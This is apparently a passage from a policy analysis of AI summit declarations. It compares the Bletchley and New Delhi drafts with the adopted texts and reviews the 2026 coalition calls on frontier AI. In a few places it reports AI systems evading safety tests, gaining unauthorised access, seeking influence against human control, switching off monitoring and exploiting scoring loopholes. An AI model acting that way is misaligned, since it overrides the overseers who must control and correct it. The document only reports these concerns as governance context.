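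The United States still did not endorse the Paris statement. It had a new president by then, and agreed language constrains a government only as much as that government wants to appear consistent. The G20 provides a clearer example. At a meeting of its finance ministers in Bengaluru in February 2023, Russia and China would no longer accept two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine from a declaration that G20 leaders had adopted three months earlier.

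The other common way to get a paragraph agreed is to use deliberately ambiguous phrases that each side can read in its own way. The New Delhi draft recognises the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A government with an AI law can say that this describes its law, and a government that opposes regulation can say that no new law is appropriate. The same paragraph mentions "the potential security aspects" without specifying whose security, so it could mean protecting AI systems from hackers or people from AI systems.

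An ambiguous phrase does little harm in a preamble. In a clause that calls for action, it postpones the disagreement until officials try to carry the clause out, when the sherpas are no longer there to settle it. Before accepting an ambiguous phrase, a drafter should be able to state what each side thinks it means. If the drafter can't, the phrase is probably just unclear.

### Fallbacks when agreement fails

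In Bengaluru, India resorted to a chair's summary, which kept the two disputed paragraphs and added a footnote recording that all members except Russia and China had agreed to them. The rest of the document could then be issued as a joint outcome. A chair's summary can also be planned from the start. When GPAI's council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, its Singaporean and South Korean co-chairs issued the account published as OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026).

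Negotiators can keep a declaration short by moving detail into an annex, but governments still have to approve the annex. Ministers at the Global India AI Summit in 2024 annexed a concept note on merging GPAI's work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Council of the European Union had its member states vote on the declaration and the note together.

A footnote is useful when a single limit applies to the whole text, as in Paris, where a footnote restricted the statement to civil uses of AI. It takes little effort to add, but is easy to overlook when somebody later quotes a paragraph on its own.

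A separate statement works for a subject that only some participants want to include. The United States and India issued their own declaration on 20 February, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The word "frontier" is missing from the New Delhi Declaration but appears in the title of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary commitments announced at the same summit, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports. A government that can accept the joint text but not every project in it can add a statement to its own vote, as Italy did over Paris, but it has to refuse if it cannot accept the text at all.

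### Common failures

Bad grammar is often the first sign of a late draft. The New Delhi text that the EU ambassadors received for approval contains the phrases "In complimentarily with existing international and other initiatives" and "we will work to fostering". The Council's cover note dates the summit 19–20 February, but the attached declaration gives 18–19 February. These slips are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that few people had time to read the text closely, and a government's lawyers may have missed more serious problems. A government that receives a text this late can endorse it or decline to, but has little chance of amending it.

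Leaks are so common that a host should plan for one. Bloomberg had the Bletchley draft while governments were still negotiating. The news service MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described the New Delhi text a day before India published it, based on a draft that the EU was considering. The Council had marked its copies for restricted distribution. An early leak does more damage than a late one, because any government that later accepts softer wording will seem to have retreated. It can also help the host. Once newspapers had reported that Britain wanted to warn of "catastrophic harm", a government that deleted the phrase risked having to defend doing so in public.

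People tend to notice an undefined term when they ask what they are joining. The Paris text announced that "founding members" had launched a platform for public-interest AI, but it did not name them or explain what membership involved. Italy's reservation was about this platform.

A clause with no actor is harder to spot, because it often reads well. The New Delhi draft takes note of "the development of a voluntary and collaborative platform" for sharing experience, without specifying who is developing it. The Paris text includes too many actors. Its "participants" include companies and civil society groups, so read literally, they too reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue, which only governments can do. A drafter can catch both faults by asking which official would have to explain if nothing happened. A sentence such as "India will open the platform by September and report on its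 use at the next summit" would have made India responsible for the New Delhi platform.

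## Two drafts compared with the texts that were adopted

Governments changed almost every passage that leaked from the Bletchley draft, but they did not change the substance of the last known New Delhi draft. The two drafts come from different stages of negotiation. Britain's draft of 16 October 2023 was still open to negotiation, while the New Delhi text that EU officials received on 10 February 2026 was finished apart from its grammar.

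### What changed at Bletchley

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quote the Bletchley draft most fully, in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, a longer copy of the Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried. A person familiar with the matter told them that the British government was close to a final version, but of the eight passages they quoted, only the two-word phrase "transformative opportunities" reached the adopted text unchanged. The table shows the main changes between the draft and the Declaration as the UK government published it.

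| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The general principle | AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely |
| The worst outcome | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from "the most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
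| Weight of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| What developers answer for | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems |
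| Measurement | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

No government seems to have said publicly which of these changes it asked for, so any explanation of them is inference. Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reports that Sunak's advisers travelled to China, the EU and the United States while trying to finish the communiqué. All three therefore had a chance to object, and British officials may also have rewritten their own text.

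Additions are harder to identify than replacements because Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft. For instance, governments state in the adopted text that frontier capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The words "and are therefore hard to predict" may be new, or Bloomberg may have ended its quotation just before them.

### "Must" and "should"

Replacing "must" with "should" turned a stated requirement into a recommendation. This had no legal effect, because the Declaration is not binding. Politically, however, a government that declares that AI must be safe can be asked who will make it safe, and campaigners could have quoted the sentence against any government without an AI law. With "should", a government can agree with the aim without committing to a way of achieving it.

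The adopted version of the same sentence gives safety more prominence. In the draft, "safe" was the second of four adjectives for AI, after "human-centric", but now it comes first and has its own phrase, "in a manner that is safe". The next words, "in such a way as to be", are clumsy after that phrase, which suggests that somebody inserted it late. Negotiators may have accepted the weaker verb in exchange for the more prominent adjective, but the two changes could just as well have come from different governments.

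The word "must" remains only once in the adopted text, where governments affirm that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle". A developer could meet that standard by considering safety without taking any action.

### Removing "dangerous"

The word "dangerous" appears in four of the passages that Bloomberg quoted but nowhere in the adopted text. This consistency suggests that officials removed it throughout in response to a single objection to the word.

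Researchers who test AI models use "dangerous capabilities" as a technical term for abilities such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They can design tests for these abilities, and a government can impose duties based on the results. "The most significant capabilities" doesn't specify what to test for, since a model's most significant capability might be translation. Replacing the first phrase with the second was probably a serious setback for anyone who hoped that the Declaration would lead to rules.

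One argument for the new wording is that it covers general abilities without anyone having to classify them in advance. The ability to write software, for example, is useful to both hospitals and criminals, and few governments would want to call it dangerous, but it could lead to serious harm. The adopted text also changes "significant" harm to "serious" harm, which is slightly stronger if it is different at all. The drafter may have only wanted to avoid using "significant" twice in one sentence.

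In the passages on developers' responsibility and transparency, "harmful" replaced "dangerous". The change matters less there because both passages kept "potentially" before the adjective.

### Influence and control

British officials had singled out misuse and control as the most significant frontier risks. The adopted text refers only to "substantial risks" that "may" arise. A government more worried about disinformation therefore no longer had to rank it lower, and the same paragraph also names disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. As a result, nobody can cite the Declaration to show that governments considered loss of control one of the most significant risks.

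The description of the control problem changed even more. The draft described an AI system acting to gain influence and weaken human control. An evaluator can test for this behaviour by giving a system the chance to get access it doesn't need, or to switch off its monitoring, and recording what it does. The adopted text refers instead to "alignment", the researchers' word for getting AI systems to do what people intend.

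Alignment covers more kinds of failure than loss of human control. A system that misreads an instruction has an alignment problem, and so does one that exploits a loophole in how its developers score it, even if neither tries to gain influence. But a minister who reads the adopted phrase will not learn what could go wrong, because it names a field of research and leaves out the loss of human control, which is the reason to worry about alignment.

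The word "seek" may have kept the draft wording from being adopted. It attributes aims to software, so a government whose advisers doubted that AI systems could have aims had a reason to refuse it. The same government could accept "unintended issues of control" without taking a position on whether AI systems can have aims.

Britain may have supplied the replacement. In its September briefing on the summit, the UK government had already described loss of control as a risk from advanced systems and said it wanted them "aligned with our values and intentions". The adopted text has "intent" but not "values", perhaps because the governments at Bletchley, including China and the United States, would have had to agree on whose values they meant.

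The Declaration does not contain the phrase "loss of control", but the UK government used it in the title of a roundtable on Bletchley's public programme. In its own account as chair, the government also recorded that participants considered potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It could use the phrase and describe these risks as pressing in its own documents without negotiating the wording.

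### The definition and the room for national law

Some of the changes made the Declaration more precise. The draft passage on frontier risks referred to the "frontier" of general-purpose AI, and the adopted version adds a definition. This definition was very likely a British contribution, because it matches almost word for word one in the British government's preparatory papers for the summit, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) quotes. Frontier models "can" perform a wide variety of tasks in the papers and "could" perform them in the Declaration, which is slightly broader because it also covers models whose abilities nobody has demonstrated yet.

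The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics had the opposite effect, because each government decides for itself what is appropriate, whereas an outsider can judge whether a metric is clear. The adopted text uses "appropriate" nine times, including five in "where appropriate" or "as appropriate".

Milligan and Deutsch also report that the European Commission was pressing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and wanted any common approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, which sorts AI systems by their level of risk. The adopted text allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk" according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which suits the EU law. But the sentence before it recommends a "pro-innovation" approach, the British government's preferred term for its own policy. The EU and Britain could both find their approach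 in the paragraph, and neither had to change its law. Under a closing note, references to countries include international organisations acting within their powers, which was useful to the EU, the only endorser that is not a state.

Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the adopted text and attributed this to its being the first of its kind and a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". The changes to the draft fit that explanation, though the compromise kept the draft's warning of catastrophic harm.

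### Six-monthly meetings and a yearly report

Britain's plans went beyond its draft declaration. A second person familiar with the discussions told Milligan and Deutsch that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months to review progress on the opportunities and risks of AI. On future meetings, the Declaration has only "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", with no month, host or schedule for later meetings.

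The UK government (2023) filled some of the gap in its press release on the first day, which announced that it had confirmed the hosts of the next summits. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would host a summit within six months and France would host one about a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place roughly on time, after six and a half months. The Paris summit followed almost nine months later, and the New Delhi summit a year after that. If the Declaration had included the six-month interval, a late host would at least have had to explain the delay.

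The proposal for a yearly "state of the science" report was more detailed. Each country attending the summit would nominate experts to an international panel of academics, which would summarise existing research but not conduct new research. The Declaration mentions neither the report nor the panel. Its nearest equivalent is a resolution to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

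The report went ahead, but outside the Declaration. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament presents the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, as a separate summit outcome. Keeping it separate let Britain avoid negotiating its terms line by line and adjust the design later, but it also meant that the Declaration did not commit its endorsers to nominate anyone or to read the report.

The Declaration also leaves out new institutions. Computing reports that a draft agenda referred to an AI safety institute, and that Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, wrote in a post that the event was not about setting up a new international institution. The adopted text refers five times to working in or with "existing" forums. Its closest reference to the national institute that Britain launched at the summit is a phrase about developing "relevant public sector capability". Supporters of an international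 AI body could cite the Declaration to argue for cooperation, but not for a new organisation.

### The New Delhi draft

The full New Delhi draft is available from the Council of the EU, so a comparison does not have to rely on excerpts chosen by a journalist. Apart from layout, the draft differs in only six places from the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published.

| Place | Draft of 10 February | Adopted text |
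|---|---|---|
| Preamble, second paragraph | "participants from (number) countries*" | "participants from countries" |
| Preamble, third paragraph | "centered" | "centred" |
| Preamble, third paragraph | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| Preamble, third paragraph | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| Science | No comma before "in order to" | A comma |
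| List at the end | "Endorsing countries", with A, B and C as placeholders | "Endorsing countries/international organizations", with names |

The other six thematic sections and the conclusion are identical, including the odd phrase "throughout the AI's lifecycle", which nobody corrected.

India deleted "(number)" instead of filling it in, so it could add endorsers without changing the declaration. An early copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) from the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 87 countries. The ministry's list now also includes Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, under the same wording. A host that expects late endorsements could also omit the number, but it should reword the sentence, because "participants from countries" tells the reader very little.

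The comparison also supports the view that India delayed publication to add endorsers. Telecomlive's *Despite differences, AI summit has set stage for cooperation* reported that discussions were continuing a day before publication, but if governments were arguing about the wording, they made no substantive changes after 10 February.

The bargaining over content must have happened earlier. The Council labelled its text of 10 February "revised", so at least one older version existed, but no earlier draft appears to be public.

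The name of the safety track changed from "Safe" to "Secure". India, Brazil and Japan co-chaired its working group, which met in Chennai on 10–11 December 2025, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website. The new name was already in the draft of 10 February. Security usually means protection against attackers, whereas safety also covers harm that a system does without one, so the new name leaves out much of what had worried the governments at Bletchley. Nothing public shows who asked for the change. It was also easy to miss. MLex, which had obtained the draft, summarised its aim as AI that is "safe and trustworthy", although the draft does not contain the word "safe".

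The Indian government discussed AI safety in public. Global Government Forum quotes Vaishnaw on the need for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and on putting human safety at the heart of AI. The joint text therefore probably omitted the subject more because of what other governments would accept, or what India thought they would accept, than because India objected to the words.

### Ten products and ten uses of "voluntary"

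The seven thematic sections of the New Delhi Declaration introduce ten products, if each playbook and guidance note counts separately. Governments "take note" of seven, the weakest verb on the diplomats' scale. They "recognize" the other three: the Trusted AI Commons, its guidance note and the guiding principles on resilient AI. The principles get the most favourable wording, because governments recognise that these "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems.

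Eight of the ten products, all but the two playbooks, are labelled "voluntary". The word appears twice more, once describing measures by industry and once, in the conclusion, describing guidelines and principles in general. "Non-binding" occurs three times, always right after "voluntary and".

The labels "voluntary" and "non-binding" add nothing in law. The Bletchley Declaration contains neither word and is no more binding than the New Delhi text. The labels' purpose may be to limit how the text is used later, since they make it harder for a UN negotiator to present the charter on access to AI as a standard that 90 countries had accepted. A drafter who reuses the passage as agreed language will probably have to keep the labels.

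The labels may also have helped to bring in the United States, although the evidence is indirect. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance the day before India published a declaration that listed the United States as an endorser. Brookings infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. The European Commission presented its endorsement of the same text as a way of "strengthening global AI governance". Both could endorse the declaration because it does not contain the word "governance".

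Dawn reported that experts faulted the declaration for offering voluntary initiatives instead of concrete pledges. They were right that it lacks pledges, but deleting the label "voluntary" would not have added any, because a government makes no promise by taking note of a platform, voluntary or not.

### Risk in the two adopted texts

The word counts in the table leave out titles and lists of countries.

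| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 10 |
| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| Loss of control | "issues of control", twice | None |
| Misuse | Named, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as main concerns | None; only "potential security aspects" |
| Everyday harms | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | None |
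| Companies' part | "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | "industry-led voluntary measures" |

Published counts of this kind need checking. Sunil Abraham's website also lists no uses of "risk" or "safety" in the New Delhi text, but it lists 57 uses of "risk" for Bletchley, about three times as many as the Declaration contains. That count probably included other documents from the summit. The website also lists no uses of "open" in the New Delhi text, although the section on economic growth mentions "open-source" applications.

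The row on companies shows that the two texts treat testing differently, which word counts alone would miss. At Bletchley, governments told the developers of the most powerful systems that they were responsible for safety, and named testing and evaluations as ways to meet that responsibility. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures and did not mention testing, except perhaps through the "benchmarks" in the Trusted AI Commons. A company that ignored the Bletchley text by ceasing to test its models would hardly be contradicting the New Delhi text.

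The governments at New Delhi did recognise one problem that those at Bletchley had left out, AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", and they underlined the importance of energy-efficient systems. The Bletchley Declaration mentions energy only as "clean energy", one of the fields in which AI could do good.

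## When governments refuse to sign

A host who wants every government to sign has to write for the most reluctant one, and may end up with a declaration that contains only weak commitments. Accepting some refusals allows stronger wording, but the governments that stay out may be the ones that matter most, because their companies build the most capable models.

Governments have tried several versions of this trade since February 2025. The table compares two summit texts with two from smaller groups: the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched in September 2026, and France's Paris Call of November 2026.

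| Text | Countries listed | Dangers of frontier AI in the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | None | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 21 by the second day | AI systems that evade safety tests and break into other systems | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 by the second day | Dangerous misuse, loss of control | No | No |

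Unlike the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, none of the four both names a danger and has American endorsement. The Paris statement names no danger, and the United States still did not endorse it, so weak wording does not guarantee that every government will sign.

### The American and British refusals in Paris

The governments that signed the Paris statement set out six priorities, from wider access to AI to closer international cooperation. They backed a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. In a short passage on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". They did not mention the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before the Paris summit.

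The French organisers had some warning that the United States and Britain might not sign. The week before the summit, *Leaked*, in the newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January and suggested that its focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might put off the Trump administration. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the United States stayed out, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign". France kept "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title, and both the United States and Britain declined to sign.

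The US government did not explain its refusal, as the Law Gazette notes. According to CSIS, it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President J.D. Vance's speech in Paris is the best public guide to its thinking. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports, and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But he still wanted "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI technology instead of strangling it, according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025).

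A spokesperson gave the British government's reasons in February, and the minister Twycross (2025) repeated them almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Britain agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

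France probably could not have satisfied both the United States and the United Kingdom with the same edit. Cutting the references to inclusion might have helped win over the US, but it would not have added the language on security that the UK wanted.

Britain's explanation did not convince some observers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. This is a little unfair, since the government was complaining about omissions. There was better reason for doubt a year later, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has even less on security and does not mention governance. On its stated grounds, Britain should have refused that text too. The obvious difference is that the United States had endorsed it. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses,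 had welcomed the Paris refusal partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but were missing from the Paris list, as Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Nobody seems to have explained these absences, and the four governments may have been slow or uninterested rather than opposed.

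### Too weak on safety, or still too safety-minded

Many AI safety researchers and campaigners would have preferred no Paris statement to the one they got. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI had already described the leaked draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

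Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised the summit more broadly and wanted leaders to treat the risks with more urgency. Transformer attributed the omission to the organisers, noting that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

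Other critics of the Paris outcome approved of its move away from safety. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance, but welcomed the shift from a "rhetoric" of existential threats. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, saw the energy observatory as an "important step forward", though he too wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks. If French drafters had added a paragraph on loss of control, they would therefore have pleased some critics and annoyed others.

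Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the text's weakness had "led countries not to sign", as Euronews (2025) reports. That fits the reasons Britain gave but doesn't explain the American refusal well. The US vice president had come to talk about opportunity, and a longer passage on catastrophe is unlikely to have persuaded his administration to sign.

### Who stayed out in Seoul

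A government can be missing from a declaration without having refused to sign it. The list of leaders in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) includes only the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Eighteen of the 28 countries on the UK government's list for Bletchley are missing from it, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya. But the leaders' session was for a small group, so most of the 18 were probably never asked to sign.

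The ministers' statement the next day is a better test because the group was larger. Of the Bletchley countries, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not endorse it. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed it, though they had not been on the original Bletchley list. The EU's endorsement at least partly made up for Ireland's absence.

China did not sign, although it took part in the summit in person and had endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm six months earlier. Beijing seems to have given no public reason. It may have disliked the plan to define thresholds for severe risk, or the fact that the United States and its allies had written the leaders' text the day before. By staying off the list without comment, China avoided the questions that Britain later faced over its refusal to sign in Paris.

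### How India brought the United States back

India got the United States and China to endorse the same summit declaration for the first time since Bletchley. China had endorsed the Paris statement, so India mainly had to win back Washington, and the New Delhi text avoids most of what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. The section that grew out of the working group on inclusion has "Access" in its title instead of "inclusion". The Paris drafters wanted AI to be "sustainable for people and the planet", whereas the New Delhi section on energy is mainly about efficiency and infrastructure. The New Delhi text has no counterpart to the Paris passage on governance. Governments instead called for cooperation that respects national sovereignty, as ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports.

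India may have made some of these choices for its own reasons, but removing "risk" and "safety" looks more like a concession to the United States than to China, which had accepted both words at Bletchley.

The United States conceded very little in return. Nothing in the text conflicted with Michael Kratsios's rejection of global governance the day before.

The New Delhi count, which includes two organisations, rose from 88 to 91 within days and later to 92. The late endorsers were Bangladesh, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. None is home to a leading developer of frontier models, so the higher count makes the text look more widely supported but does little to change how companies build or test AI.

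Analysts had thought strong pledges unlikely because of the summit's broad focus and the vague promises of earlier meetings, according to *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, published in Bahrain by The Daily Tribune. Critics complained afterwards that the declaration lacked pledges and did not name the dangers. In exchange for the weaker text, India got both powers to sign. Switzerland, the next host, can therefore start from a list that includes both, and neither would have to explain why it was rejoining.

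But the United States also benefited from refusing. It stayed out of one declaration and signed a more acceptable one a year later, apparently without changing its own position. Any large government can conclude that refusing to sign may get it a better text.

### The September Call

By September 2026, some leaders had stopped waiting for a text everyone could endorse. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland, and France was pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and security.

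A text message is much faster than a round of sherpa meetings, but it mostly reaches leaders who already know and broadly agree with one another. This helps explain the strong wording and some of the gaps in the list.

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call on 21 September, just before the leaders' week at the UN. It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include the president and prime minister of Finland and the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, the Dutch government's copy listed signatories from 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

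The first list includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so Zeff and colleagues are only partly right to describe the group as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers.

The leaders gave a reason for acting now. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, according to the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They then made three requests:

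- They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
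- They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution for AI.

The leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not commit to passing any law. A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory for all companies. A stricter version might have read "We will require developers to test frontier models before release in our countries". Each leader would then have had to defend that commitment at home, so perhaps fewer would have replied within ten minutes.

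On 22 September, Stanciuc named the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, as absent from the Call, along with the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Macron's absence is surprising, given his talks with Carney, but he was to present his own text seven weeks later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted instead to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

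### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, at the Élysée Palace or by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security differs from the summit declarations because companies signed it alongside governments and made promises of their own.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society bodies and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the civil society bodies and one company, Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state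 and government and 11 AI leaders.

The wording of the published copies also differs. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". In the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the same list ends with "verification". The drafters may have added the word late, and Canada may have published an earlier version. Verification is one of the most contested subjects in any agreement on AI, and Canada could now argue that it never agreed to include it. A host can avoid this problem by circulating one final text and asking the other participants to link to it.

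Some of the promises are more specific than those in any of the summit declarations. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to build in ways to shut down any model they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

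Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could read this as permission to carry on as before. The shutdown promise covers only what a developer controls, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For those models, developers merely "acknowledge" the risk that somebody will remove the safeguards. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this promise has no effect in countries without such standards.

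CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The text sets no shared limits on risk and no deadlines. Without such limits, a developer can report a dangerous capability, release the model and still keep its commitments.

Even so, the signatories agreed to language that had been dropped at Bletchley three years earlier. They named "loss of control" and "dangerous misuse", especially misuse involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. France could keep these phrases because it had fewer governments to satisfy.

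The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed without their own government. For promises about how to test or shut down a model, a developer's signature may matter more than the signature of a government with no large AI company. But a company can withdraw more easily, since it does not need to consult a parliament or an ally before changing its policy.

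### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN hosted the special summit in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

The summit's Call to Action focuses on unequal access. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in poorer countries. Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said they also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models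 under human control.

Mottley's argument linking money to safety is that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted to make this "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports. A small state with no AI developers could demand this as a customer, though a company might decide the market was not worth the trouble.

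It is harder to tell who supports the Call to Action. The two hosts clearly do, but there appears to be no list of endorsing countries, so nobody can hold a particular government to it. In this respect it resembles a chair's summary, despite its more ambitious title. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the summit to call for talks on a risk management framework. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for those talks.

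Some governments have already linked the Bridgetown text to the September text. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Finland helped launch the Call and so has an interest in making this claim, though Mottley's remark about human control gives it some support.

### Does a coalition move the absent powers?

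Supporters of coalition texts expect them to make it harder for governments to stay out. Each new signature makes the absent governments more conspicuous, and they have a finished text to sign if they change their minds. Events in autumn 2026 offer some evidence for this. Britain and Japan were absent from the September Call but had signed the Paris Call by 10 November, and the Paris text cites the September one as part of its groundwork. By Macron's count, the number of leaders behind the Paris Call tripled in two weeks.

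The Paris Call does not repeat the September proposal for an international institution. On incidents, its signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Britain and Japan may therefore have joined because the text had moved closer to their positions, much as the New Delhi text had moved closer to that of the United States.

The opposing argument is that a coalition text hardens the division. A government that had no part in the drafting will see the wording as somebody else's, and joining late can look like giving in. Wildeford thought that the Paris statement of 2025 had "fractured the international community", even though France had meant it for everyone. Støre has publicly contrasted his position with the American president's, telling Zeff and colleagues that he hears the president saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China". That would make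 it harder for President Trump to sign Støre's text.

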